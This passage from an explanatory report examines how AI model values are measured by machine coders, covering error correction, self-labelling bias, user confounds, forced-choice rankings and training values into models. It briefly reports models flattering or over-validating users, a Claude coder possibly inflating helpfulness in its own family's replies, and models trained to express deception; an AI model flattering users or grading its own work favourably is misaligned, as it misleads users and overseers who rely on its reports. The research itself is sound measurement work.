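| Coder doesn't apply it | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The coder labels 2.88% of replies as expressing dominance, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of those labels are false positives. The relative error is much smaller for common labels. If half the replies expressed dominance, the same coder would report a rate of 46%.

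*False alarms matter more when the list of labels is long.* In the July 2026 study, Claude judged 339 values for each conversation. If its specificity were 99%, it would add about three false values to an average conversation. For comparison, Huang and colleagues found about four values per conversation in total.

If researchers know the two error rates, they can work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the fact that the observed rate combines true cases the coder finds with false alarms:

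observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0088 ÷ 0.88, which is 1%.

The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. Suppose the researchers assume a specificity of 98% when it is really 97%. The coder will report 3.87%, which the formula will turn into 2.1%, about twice the true rate. If the specificity is really 99%, the formula gives −0.1%, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity and specificity of 60% each, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one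 percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to real data. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 test pairs, GPT-5.4 found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of the 94 others. The study used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates to get a confidence interval. It varied the rates because they are uncertain, as 91 out of 94 is compatible with a specificity from about 91% to 99%. That range would be far too wide for studying a value that appears in 1% of replies.

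A low reported rate can also hide a common problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a machine judge that looked for defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. The judge found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present, and in one part of the data it reported none. No formula can recover the true rate from a zero like that. A zero in a table of values or portrayals is therefore weak evidence that the value or portrayal is absent, unless tests have shown that the coder can detect it.

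Comparisons between models are safer if the coder makes the same errors for each. If one model expresses dominance in 1% of replies and another in 2%, the coder in the example reports 2.88% and 3.76%. The order is right, but the second model's rate looks only 1.3 times as high instead of twice as high. However, a difference in style could cause more false alarms for one model than for the other, and so be mistaken for a difference in values. If both models have a true rate of 1%, but the coder gives false alarms on 2% of the first model's replies that don't express dominance and 4% of the second's, it reports 2.88% and 4.86%.

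The same could happen between languages, which is why Anthropic tested translated conversations. Translation keeps the content the same, so a change in the label suggests that the coder treats the languages differently. But a translated reply may read differently from one Claude wrote in Hindi, and the coder could make different mistakes on each.

### Combining human and machine labels

People can label a few hundred responses carefully, while a machine can label hundreds of thousands with some bias. A method called *PPI++*, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, combines the two:

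estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate in the whole collection − machine rate in the sample)

Suppose people read 500 randomly chosen replies and find encouragement in 30% of them. A machine labels 36% of the same replies as encouraging, and 40% of the whole collection of 100,000. If λ is 1, the estimate is 30 + (40 − 36), or 34%. The machine's 40% was too high because it over-labels, and the human 30% was probably too low because the sample happened to contain a smaller share of encouraging replies than the collection.

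Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the machine's labels follow the human ones closely, λ is near 1 and the large collection adds a lot of information. If the two sets of labels are almost unrelated, λ is near 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human sample.

Rare labels remain hard to check, because a random sample of 500 replies will contain only about five examples of a value that appears in 1% of replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to allocate human labelling to narrow the confidence interval. Its method uses the Rogan–Gladen correction and includes uncertainty about the coder's error rates in the interval. The value studies generally report their machine counts without this kind of correction.

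All these methods need people to read some of the responses, preferably from the collection under study. Huang and colleagues' reviewers read conversations that users had sent as feedback, and the pilot's outside groups could read only WildChat. Error rates from one collection may not hold in another, as happened with the questions that failed on Claude data. But a company can check the coding on a small sample under its own privacy controls. Anthropic's staff read 200 real conversations to check Clio's summaries, and they could do the same for labels such as warmth and caution.

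### Changing the coder or the prompt

Researchers usually choose a model and write a prompt before they test a coder. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how far those choices can change a study's conclusions. It tested 2,361 hypotheses using more than 13 million labels that 18 models produced for 37 tasks in computational social science. Some combination of model and prompt could produce a false effect in 94.4% of cases where there was no real one, and some combination could hide a real effect in 98.1% of cases where there was one.

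Those figures describe what researchers could get by trying many options and keeping the one they liked. They don't mean that 94.4% of such findings are false. But even honest researchers have to choose a model and a prompt, and their risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models and prompts. Framing is close to what this report calls portrayal. Neither high accuracy nor careful prompting removed the risk.

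StoryScope shows that design choices also affect which patterns researchers look for. Russell and colleagues had GPT-5.1 convert stories into structured forms before comparing them. When they compared the raw text instead, only six of the 20 most useful questions were the same. The raw text led to questions about humour and vocabulary, while the forms led to questions about emotional arcs and flashbacks.

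The number of questions in a prompt mattered too. When Gemini 3 Flash had to answer all 304 questions about a story at once, it answered 68.4% of them, often skipping those about time and how the story reveals information. Splitting the questions by subject raised the share answered to 95.4%. A researcher who used the single prompt and treated a missing answer as "no" could have underestimated how common flashbacks were.

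A second coder can show which results are robust. *Lessons Without Borders?* used two coders, and the difference between human and AI morals was in the same direction with both, but its size varied.

### When Claude labels Claude

In both of Anthropic's value studies, the model that labeled the responses came from the same family as the models that wrote them. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels in the July 2026 study, in which a third of the conversations were its own.

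Shared training could affect the labels. Developers train Claude models to be helpful, so a Claude coder may look for helpfulness and find it. It may also recognise a principle that the reply was meant to follow and credit the reply for it, even if the reply followed it badly. It might not mention habits that all Claude models share, because it treats them as normal.

Huang and colleagues accept that this bias may exist, but argue that a Claude coder may also be more accurate because it may better understand the principles behind the replies. They say they tried to limit bias with careful prompts and human checks, and that the prompts didn't identify the assistant as Claude, though it was often recognisable. The argument about understanding is plausible for cases such as the chatbot that declined to rule on Islamic law, where a coder has to see that the refusal was deliberate, but it's less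 convincing as a defence of the frequencies. The human reviewers saw the coder's labels before judging them, so they may not have noticed if the labels slightly overstated helpfulness.

Comparisons within the Claude family remove some of the bias. The July study measures each model against the average of all three, so a bias that affects them equally cancels out. But if Sonnet 4.6 judges its own replies differently from those of the Opus models, the bias will look like a difference between the models. Anthropic cites as support that the profiles match users' impressions. This makes it unlikely that the profiles are entirely an artefact, but it doesn't show that the differences are the right size.

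A direct test for self-labelling bias would have Claude, another company's model and human coders label replies from both models. If Claude found more helpfulness than the other coders did in both models' replies, that could reflect a lower threshold for applying the label. Self-labelling bias would appear as a larger gap for Claude's own replies. Researchers could avoid using private data by sending public prompts to both models.

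The same question arises in StoryScope, where Gemini 3 Flash wrote a sixth of the stories and then answered questions about all of them. Russell and colleagues did not tell the model who wrote each story, but it might still answer differently about stories that show its own writing habits. Two people checked 12 stories and could easily have missed such a difference.

### Does counting lose the meaning?

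Better statistics don't help if a response has no single correct label. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, argue that this is common for cultural work such as stories, letters and conversations. Drawing on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, they say that meaning depends on context, that different communities can reasonably understand the same text in different ways, and that some texts are valuable partly because they are ambiguous. A score can therefore fail to capture what matters in such work.

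Suppose an AI tells someone who asks about moving abroad, "Talk to your parents first." The value this expresses depends on who is asking. It might be safety for a 17-year-old, respect for family for a 35-year-old whose parents expect to be consulted, or obedience for someone trying to leave a controlling home. If the coder always chooses "respect for family", coding a million more conversations will make the count more precise but no more accurate. Huang and colleagues raise a related concern about their own labels, which summarise conversations in many languages with a few English words.

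This is a strong objection to treating every disagreement between coders as an error. StoryScope's two annotators disagreed on nearly a quarter of the items, and some of those items may have had two good answers. A researcher could keep both answers and report how often readers disagree. A single majority label would hide that a story's ending is ambiguous, and ambiguity is one feature that distinguishes human stories from AI ones.

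The objection is weaker when the question is narrow. Readers may disagree about what a homecoming means in a Norwegian story and still agree that the heroine came home. If she comes home in nearly every story, that pattern needs explaining however readers interpret it. Gerbner's coders were likewise more reliable about who a character was than about whether that character was good. Counts are therefore most trustworthy for features that require little interpretation, but many of the values and portrayals that researchers care about require a lot.

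Kommers and colleagues want evaluation to involve people, take account of context and go through repeated revision, much as understanding a whole poem changes how someone reads a line, which then changes how they understand the poem. Rettberg and Wigers did something similar when they noticed an unusual count of the word "stand" and went back to the Palestinian stories. Researchers working with private logs can't go back to the text this way. If they receive a cluster called "uncritical sycophancy", they can't open the conversations to find out whether Claude was flattering people or agreeing with people who were right.

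## Does a profile describe the model or the people using it?

If every label in a study is right, the value profile accurately summarizes the replies. It still might not describe the model, because each reply responds to what a user wrote.

### One model with two sets of users

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. The same model runs on two services, one popular with students and the other with office workers. It mentions growth in 80% of its career advice replies to people under 30 and in 20% of those to older people. It mentions growth in 10% of its coding replies, whoever asks. These are the replies that mention growth in 1,000 conversations from each service.

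| Type of conversation | Student service | Office service |
|---|---|---|
| Career advice, user under 30 | 480 of 600 | 40 of 50 |
| Career advice, older user | 40 of 200 | 30 of 150 |
| Code | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 |
| All | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |

A researcher who didn't know the two services used the same model would think one model cared far more about growth than the other.

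Controlling for the task means comparing career advice with career advice and code with code. The two services then have identical rates for code, but their rates for career advice are 65% and 35% because this comparison doesn't account for users' ages. If both services had equal numbers of the two tasks, their overall rates would be 37.5% and 22.5%, so the control cuts the gap from 39 points to 15. Controlling for age as well would remove the remaining gap, but the researcher could do this only if they could tell how old the users were.

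Anthropic's July 2026 study controlled for users' own values, among other things, but Anthropic says factors such as users' age, profession and region might still affect Claude's values, whether users mention them or only hint at them through tone and style. Users may also choose a model for its character. Someone who wants frank criticism might pick a model known for it, then ask in a way that invites it.

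Controlling for the user's values can also remove too much. Suppose a user asks about a job in another city, the model asks how the move would affect their children, and the user replies that family comes first. The coder records family as one of the user's values. The control then discounts the model's later remarks about family, even though the model brought the subject up.

Suh and Chang's classifier could still tell collections apart after they were matched on the usual categories, so those categories leave out a lot. Suh and Chang also tried the reverse, choosing subsets that looked alike to the classifier without using the categories. Most of the differences in category disappeared. For one pair of collections, the difference in what users were trying to do fell from 13 percentage points to 1.6, barely more than the 1.3 points between random halves of a single collection. The users'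 wording therefore carries most of the information in the categories, and a good deal more. Much of that information is in the first message. With three collections to choose from, the classifier was right 69% of the time from that message alone and 73% from all of a user's messages.

Suh and Chang then tested whether such differences affect measurements of a model. They trained one small model on each collection to imitate its users, and had these simulated users bring the same 100 maths problems to two assistants, revealing each problem a little at a time. The larger assistant, Qwen2.5-14B, solved 10% of the problems with users modelled on WildChat's first release and 27% with users modelled on ShareChat, a set of publicly shared conversations. Qwen and a smaller Llama model were level with the WildChat users, but Qwen led by 25% to 14% with users modelled on another collection, ShareGPT.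 The assistants and problems were the same throughout, so these differences came from the simulated users. However, the experiment measured skill instead of values, and its simulated users had to keep their messages under 26 words, which real people don't.

### Short answers, essays and advice

Fixed prompts remove the differences between users, but the profile may then depend on the form of the question. Nair and Wang (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* with 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of the values behind each action. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly, with honesty and courage in favour and privacy and independence against.

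In the short version, a model chose an action. Nair and Wang worked out its priorities with TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates individual players from the results of team games. They treated each value as a player and each action as a team. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values it preferred. Values that tended to appear earlier received higher scores.

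The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. Training the models as assistants improved the match only modestly. Even the number of arguments affected the priorities, with lists of 5 differing more from lists of 10 and 20 than those two differed from each other.

Some of this mismatch is probably noise. If two measures are themselves unreliable, the highest correlation they can be expected to show is:

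highest correlation = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, two measures of the same priorities would correlate at only 0.59. One of the five model families, OLMo, wrote quite different essays when it repeated the task, and its short and long answers also matched poorly. The two measures also capture different things. A model might open an essay on Emma with privacy because that's the obvious concern, and still advise her to be open. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and are now old.

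Newer models also rank values differently depending on how the question is asked. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. They then gave the models concrete conflicts between those values, such as a government plan for mass surveillance to prevent terrorism. Benevolence and tradition ranked higher in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models, and conformity ranked lower for nine.

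On average, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction on a given value. If each had moved at random, the average would have been about 6.2, so the overall pattern is less striking than the results for benevolence and tradition. The choice of scenarios may explain part of the pattern, since some situations give a model more reason to defend tradition than a questionnaire does.

Pourdavood found much more consistency in Claude Sonnet 4 after asking it each of the 55 survey questions five times. Of the 47 questions that got more than one usable answer, 40 got the same answer every time. On 31 of the 47, Claude's answers fell outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, it rated how justifiable homosexuality is as 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02.

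Pourdavood's description of these positions as beyond those of any human population rests on comparing one respondent with national averages. A country can average 10 only if everybody in it answers 10. In the country that averaged 9.02, most people must have answered 9 or 10. Claude's answers are therefore not extreme for a person, though they would be extreme as national averages.

The advice requests covered the same subjects. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks what to do after their 19-year-old son comes out as gay. A separate instance of the same model rated each piece of advice on the original survey scale, and a human coder who checked 40 of the ratings almost always agreed. Claude presented several views but leaned toward one in 61% of the replies, and gave a clear recommendation in 30%. It left the matter to the user's culture or values in only 3.5%.

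Telling Claude where the user lived made almost no difference. Pourdavood added a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt", naming each of twelve countries in turn. The average shift was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and no country's shift was statistically significant. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that Claude is disproportionately likely to mirror the values users express in real conversations, because living in Egypt isn't a value, and the user may disagree with most Egyptians. Claude might have adapted more to a user who described their own beliefs.

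Claude's advice leans the same way as its survey answers, but perhaps less strongly. Claude often gave the highest possible answer in the survey, while the coder never placed its advice above 9 on a ten-point scale. Claude may be more moderate when it gives advice, or the coder may have avoided the ends of the scale.

Pourdavood also removed the instruction that told Claude it was completing a survey. Refusals rose from 14.9% to 44.4%, but on the 33 questions Claude answered both with and without the instruction, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.98. Pourdavood concludes that the instruction gives Claude permission to state positions it already has. That is plausible for the 33 questions. The other 22, many of them about religion or about which groups Claude would object to as neighbours, provide no evidence for or against the conclusion.

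### Rankings from forced choices

Another method makes a model choose between two options at a time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* uses it to rank prominent people, companies and countries for models that include Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One question is "Which of these two people do you trust more to do the right thing?" Each pair appears in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. The results become scores like those of chess players, which give the chance that the model will choose A over B:

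chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means the model should choose A about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%.

The Center for AI Safety describes the results as each model's own preferences and values. But the method will produce a ranking even if the model has few preferences. The dashboard leaves out refusals, so if a model refused 90% of the comparisons, its ranking would be based only on the other 10%.

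In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in dilemmas. A forced choice can hide how often models would answer "equal" or "depends". When the abstract questions allowed those answers, the models gave them at least 48% of the time, and some gave them every time.

Leaving out those undecided answers made the abstract rankings better predictors of the choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that the model has some firm priorities, which forced choices had mixed with many near-ties. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. However, so many answers were neutral that few choices were left to rank,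 which makes this result weaker evidence against the abstract rankings.

Forced choices also depend on the model's task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same pairs of options while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script, or had no other task. Some of the more than 1.2 million choices they collected were about 15 countries, with questions such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The gap between the average ranks of countries in the Global North (broadly, the richer ones) and the Global South changed by 1.9 places between tasks on the subjective questions, but by only 0.4 on the factual ones.

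Compared with its own average, each of the five models was more favourable to the North when asked a bare question with no other task, and more favourable to the South when writing a video script. The dashboard uses bare questions, so its results are not a neutral average of other uses.

In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues used choices between 50 outcomes to work out exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another. The median change in these rates between tasks was a factor of 2.47, so a rate of two to one in a news article could become about five to one in a Reddit post. The models' broad ranking of different kinds of outcome hardly changed, though.

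A model's choices when writing a video script may reflect what suits the script rather than the model's own preferences, and the same could be true of its choices in a quiz.

Across these studies, the methods agree best on broad directions and strong priorities, but differ on the strength of preferences and the order of similarly preferred options. This is a problem for the dashboard because a ranking of every person or company consists largely of close comparisons.

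### Training values into a model

Experiments that change either the model or the prompt and hold the other constant can separate their contributions, which comparing methods can't do. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models to express 15 different values, one at a time. They started from four public datasets of paired responses, in which a person or a model had marked one response as better, and had a machine coder label the values in each response. To train for honesty, for example, they kept the pairs in which only one response expressed honesty and trained the model to prefer that response, whichever one the original rater had preferred.

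They did this with eight versions of the Llama, OLMo and Mistral models. Some were base models, which predict text but have not been trained as assistants. The researchers then collected replies to 6,360 IssueBench prompts and counted how often the chosen value appeared. They also tested a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to express the value. These are the averages over all 15 values for six of the eight versions.

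| Model | No change | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| OLMo 2, base | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| Mistral, base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1, assistant | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2, assistant | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral, assistant | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

Training made the base models express a value several times as often with no change to the prompts, so part of a profile can come from the model. But in the finished assistants, the extra training added less than two percentage points, while a single instruction added between 13 and 51. A company building a product on one of these assistants could change the assistant's profile far more with an instruction than Arora and colleagues did by retraining it. Their training was fairly light, though, and settings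 that let the models move further from their original behaviour had larger effects on most values.

Some values were easier to instil than others. When the researchers used both training and an instruction, justice appeared in about 50% of replies after training on 3,590 pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14% after training on 15,758. The prompts probably favoured justice, which comes up more naturally than curiosity in an essay on a political issue. Deception appeared in 9% of replies and violence in 3%, though these had the smallest training sets. When the researchers tried to instil deception in models that already had some training as assistants, the most common values in the replies were transparency and accountability.

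The training also changed values it did not target. Models trained for creativity expressed innovation, and models trained for justice expressed fairness. These pairs are so close in meaning that the result may reflect the coder's vocabulary as much as the models' behaviour. A separate test of 500 harmful requests gives clearer evidence. Models trained for empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more often than before. Those trained for creativity refused less often, and were even more compliant than those trained for deception or violence. These models also had the instruction, which may have caused some of the change.

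Whichever value they were trained on, the models also became more empathetic and validating towards users. Arora and colleagues treat this as a side effect of instilling values. But if training for violence and training for honesty both have this effect, the cause may be something all the training data shares. Training a model on randomly chosen pairs from the same datasets would help settle this.

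### When the user pushes back

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model and a user favour opposing values. They staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a second model that played the user. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, and five set universalism against power. The assistants were Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

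Liscio and colleagues used a *linear probe* instead of labelling the text. The probe is a simple formula that estimates which values are present from a model's internal activity. The researchers subtracted the score for one value from the score for the other. When nothing pushed them toward either value, all three assistants leaned toward self-direction and universalism.

When a user argued for one value, the assistant usually moved toward it. This reversed which value the assistant favoured in conversations about power, but not in those about security. Liscio and colleagues then steered the assistant toward one value, either with instructions or by directly altering its internal activity, while the user argued for the other. The value the assistant had initially favoured came out ahead in 39 of 48 combinations of model, pair of values, steering method and direction. It made little difference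 whether the assistant or the user was arguing for that value.

Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's bias decides which side wins. A simpler explanation is that the instruction and the user push the assistant in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. Suppose an assistant starts at +1, its instruction moves it by −0.8, and the user moves it by +0.8. It ends where it started, and Liscio and colleagues count this as a win for the original value. On either explanation, the default belongs to the assistant, not the user.

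The average over ten turns can hide a quick change. When Qwen was instructed to favour self-direction and the user argued for security, its score fell from 2.10 after the first reply to between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second onward. A test that stopped after one reply would have greatly overstated how well the instruction worked. Altering the model's internal activity sometimes held up better, but in some directions it made the replies loop.

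The probe may overstate how much the assistant follows the user. It reads the model's activity after the whole conversation, so its scores may partly reflect the values in the user's own messages. Liscio and colleagues also didn't check the scores against human judgements of these conversations.

### Three readings of "the model's values"

People who talk about a model's values can mean at least three things.

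The values in a profile may be no more than patterns in text. On this reading, a model produces sentences about honesty because its training data contained many of them, not because of anything stable in the model. The best evidence for this would be profiles that change unpredictably when researchers reword or repeat a question. *Do LLMs Have Values?* raises this possibility after finding that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half the questions in a subjective task, even with little randomness in their settings. But the task was to predict the emoji in a tweet, and a person with firm principles might also answer that inconsistently. Claude's identical answers to 40 survey questions are hard to reconcile with this reading.

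They may instead mean stable dispositions. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water even while it is dry. Similarly, a model could be disposed to recommend caution without having beliefs or feelings about it. Evidence for this reading is stronger if a profile based on one set of requests predicts the replies to a different set, and if the profile persists despite attempts to change it. The defaults in Liscio and colleagues' conversations support this reading. So does Pourdavood's finding that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave nearly the same survey answers as Sonnet, which suggests that the answers come from something in the way Anthropic trains its models.

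Finally, the values may be products of the exchange, in which case it makes little sense to ask what they are apart from a particular user and task. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Zhang and colleagues, who asked each model to argue for one side of a conflict, then for the other, and compared the results with its neutral answer. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value was strongest when the model argued for it, weaker in the neutral answer and weakest when the model argued against it. This shows that models can change the values they express on request, but it doesn't rule out underlying values that stay the same, since a barrister can also argue either side without changing their mind.

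The second and third readings are closer than they seem, because a disposition can depend on circumstances. A model may reliably be warm with anxious users and brisk with programmers. Zhang and colleagues also found limits to context's effects. Under time pressure and high stakes, for example, the models tended to give less weight to pleasure and more to security and achieving goals.

Researchers could test these readings by having several models talk to the same range of users, with each request worded in several ways. If one model were more cautious than another by about the same amount with every group of users, that would favour stable dispositions. If which model was more cautious depended on the group, the values would be better described as products of the exchange. If the models' ranking changed from one wording to the next with no pattern, the profile would describe little more than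 the text itself. Suh and Chang's maths test used most of this design, with seven groups of simulated users and two assistants, and the larger assistant's lead ranged from nothing to ten points. Coding the values in such conversations, instead of marking the answers right or wrong, would show how much of a profile stays the same when the users change.

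## Do many responses reveal what judging them one by one misses?

Some patterns show up only when researchers compare many responses, and there is a short proof of this for one kind of pattern. But an average can hide a rare, disastrous response that someone judging responses one by one would catch. Some patterns first found by comparing many responses are also easy to recognise in a single text afterwards.

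### Four patterns that no single response contains

| Pattern | Example | What researchers have to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed frequency | Women make up at least 80% of a model's fictional lawyers | The count with a baseline |
| Absence | The word "gun" never appears in 50 Palestinian stories | The list of what appears with a list of what could have |
| Sameness | Most replies compare time to a river | The replies with each other |
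| Difference in treatment | Two users with different names get different help with the same request | Replies to one group with replies to another |

Judging responses one by one could in principle show that a subject comes up too often, too rarely or never, because all of these can be found by counting. A judge would only have to note whether each reply mentions family, for example, but a judge using a checklist of faults has no reason to do so.

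Showing that something is rare also takes a fairly large collection. As a rule of thumb, if something never appears in n independent responses, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. The 50 Palestinian stories without a gun are therefore consistent with a true rate of up to 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 stories, all without a gun.

Averaging scores for individual replies cannot measure how repetitive a collection is. Suppose every reply in one collection compares time to a river, and every reply in another compares it to a weaver. Two replies picked at random from the same collection always match. If the two collections are mixed in equal parts, two random replies match only half the time. But the average of any reply-by-reply score in the mixture is exactly halfway between the averages in the two originals. If both originals get the top score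 for repetitiveness, so does the mixture, even though it is half as repetitive. A judge could instead write down the image in each reply, but someone would then have to compare the notes, which is aggregate analysis.

Sameness can show up even in a small sample, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of replies. Twenty characters form 190 pairs. About 14 of those pairs would share a name at the 7.3% rate Mozo Quesada and colleagues found in AI fiction, and fewer than one would at the 0.4% rate they reached with their alternative method.

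To find a difference in treatment, researchers need to know who was asking. A plain explanation of mortgages without formulas may be an excellent answer. But if women usually get that answer and men usually get the formulas, something is wrong, even though every reply is good. One pair of replies isn't enough to show this pattern, because a chatbot can give the same person two different answers to the same question.

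### A gap too small to see in one conversation

In Anthropic's July 2026 comparison of Claude models, the averages for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38 standard deviations apart on the scale from deference to caution. Assume that each model's conversations follow a bell curve one standard deviation wide. The difference between a random Opus conversation and a random Sonnet one then has an average of 0.38 and a standard deviation of √2, which gives:

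chance that the Opus conversation is more cautious = Φ(0.38 ÷ √2) ≈ 61%

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If the models did not differ, the result would be 50%. Someone comparing one conversation from each model would get the models' order wrong 39% of the time, even with a perfect measure of caution.

The number of conversations needed to detect the gap is:

n per model = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.38² ≈ 109

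The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The same assumptions show how the evidence builds up when someone gets a batch of conversations from just one of the two models and has to use the conversations' average position to guess which model it was.

| Conversations in the batch | Chance of guessing the model correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
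| 10 | 73% |
| 25 | 83% |
| 100 | 97% |

A judge who only passes or fails each reply could find the same gap, but would need more conversations. Suppose the judge fails any conversation more than two standard deviations toward caution. Opus would fail 3.9% of the time and Sonnet 1.6%. Detecting that difference with the same reliability takes about 800 conversations per model instead of 109, because pass-or-fail verdicts lose most of the information about how cautious each reply was.

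A small gap in averages can also matter because it can mean a large gap in those failure rates. Opus would produce about 39,000 very cautious conversations per million, compared with about 16,000 for Sonnet. These estimates assume that the bell curve holds far from the average, where such assumptions are most likely to fail.

The figure of 109 understates the work involved. It applies only once the scale from deference to caution exists, and Anthropic needed a much larger collection to build that scale. It also applies only if the conversations are independent, so researchers would need more if a few users supplied most of them.

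A very large collection can detect differences too small to matter. With roughly 103,000 conversations per model, the same formula gives a smallest detectable gap of about 0.012 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, one model would be the more cautious in 50.3% of pairs. Anthropic describes the differences it found as small relative to the variation across conversations, which is a fairer summary than their statistical significance.

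### The same request from John and Amanda

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes an early large study of differences in treatment. Most research on fairness in AI had looked at decisions about people, such as screening job applicants. OpenAI studied how a chatbot treats the person using it, which it calls *first-person fairness*. ChatGPT often has access to a user's name, either because the user gives it when asking for help with an email or because the memory feature stored it from an earlier conversation.

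The researchers kept the request the same and changed the user's name. For example, ChatGPT answered a set of public chats once for a user called John and once for a user called Amanda. GPT-4o judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype, without being told which response went with which name. People rated the same chats to check its judgments. OpenAI also had GPT-4o look for patterns in private transcripts and shared only the trends with the researchers. The study covered six models, 66 tasks, two genders, and four racial and ethnic groups.

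The quality of the answers, including their accuracy, did not depend on the name. GPT-4o judged that differences reflected harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in around 1% of cases in some domains for older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate. Long, open-ended tasks were the most affected, and "Write a story" produced more stereotypes than any other prompt tested.

OpenAI also reports that fewer than 1% of the differences caused by names reflected a harmful stereotype. If both figures use the same cases, names must have changed more than a tenth of the answers. Most of those differences were in things like tone, detail and the complexity of the language. Users with female-sounding names also got stories with female protagonists more often. Some users might like that and others might not, but none of them could discover the pattern from their own story.

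A rate of one in a thousand is hard to measure. Someone who read 100 pairs of responses would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one stereotype. The rater's errors are a bigger problem, because a false-alarm rate of 1% would be ten times the reported rate. One solution is to rate every pair again with the names swapped. If the rater found stereotypes in 0.6% of the real pairs and 0.5% of the swapped ones, the best estimate of the real effect would be 0.1%. OpenAI says it looked for stereotypes beyond what chance would produce.

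GPT-4o agreed with the human raters on gender more than 90% of the time, but less often on race and ethnicity. It also found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender, which may mean that ChatGPT produced fewer or that GPT-4o was worse at detecting them. The study was limited mainly to English and to common American names, and names are only one of the clues users give about themselves.

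OpenAI made the method part of its standard evaluations. OpenAI's safety report for the later model GPT-5.5 includes a first-person fairness evaluation.

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gives the model more information about the user than a name. It states the user's age, gender and nationality before each request for advice, with two options for each, so every request has eight versions. Stating these details makes the user's identity unmistakable, but it also makes differences in the answers harder to interpret. An immigrant who asks about work may need to hear about visas, so giving them the same advice as everyone else could be worse than giving them different advice.

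*The Personalization Trap* (2025) places user profiles in the memory of 15 models and tests how well the models understand emotions. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) has people paste 13 set questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, which contain whatever memories and custom instructions they have built up. These accounts are more realistic than invented profiles, but the researchers can't control what differs between two users. If a man and a woman get different answers, the reason could be their gender or anything else the chatbot remembers about them.

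### What averages hide

A value profile would be a poor way to detect that a model occasionally helps someone build a weapon. Suppose ten of the 103,000 Sonnet conversations contained dangerously accommodating replies that scored five standard deviations toward deference. They would move the model's average by 0.0005 standard deviations, far below the smallest detectable gap. It would take about 250 such conversations to have a good chance of detecting a change in the average.

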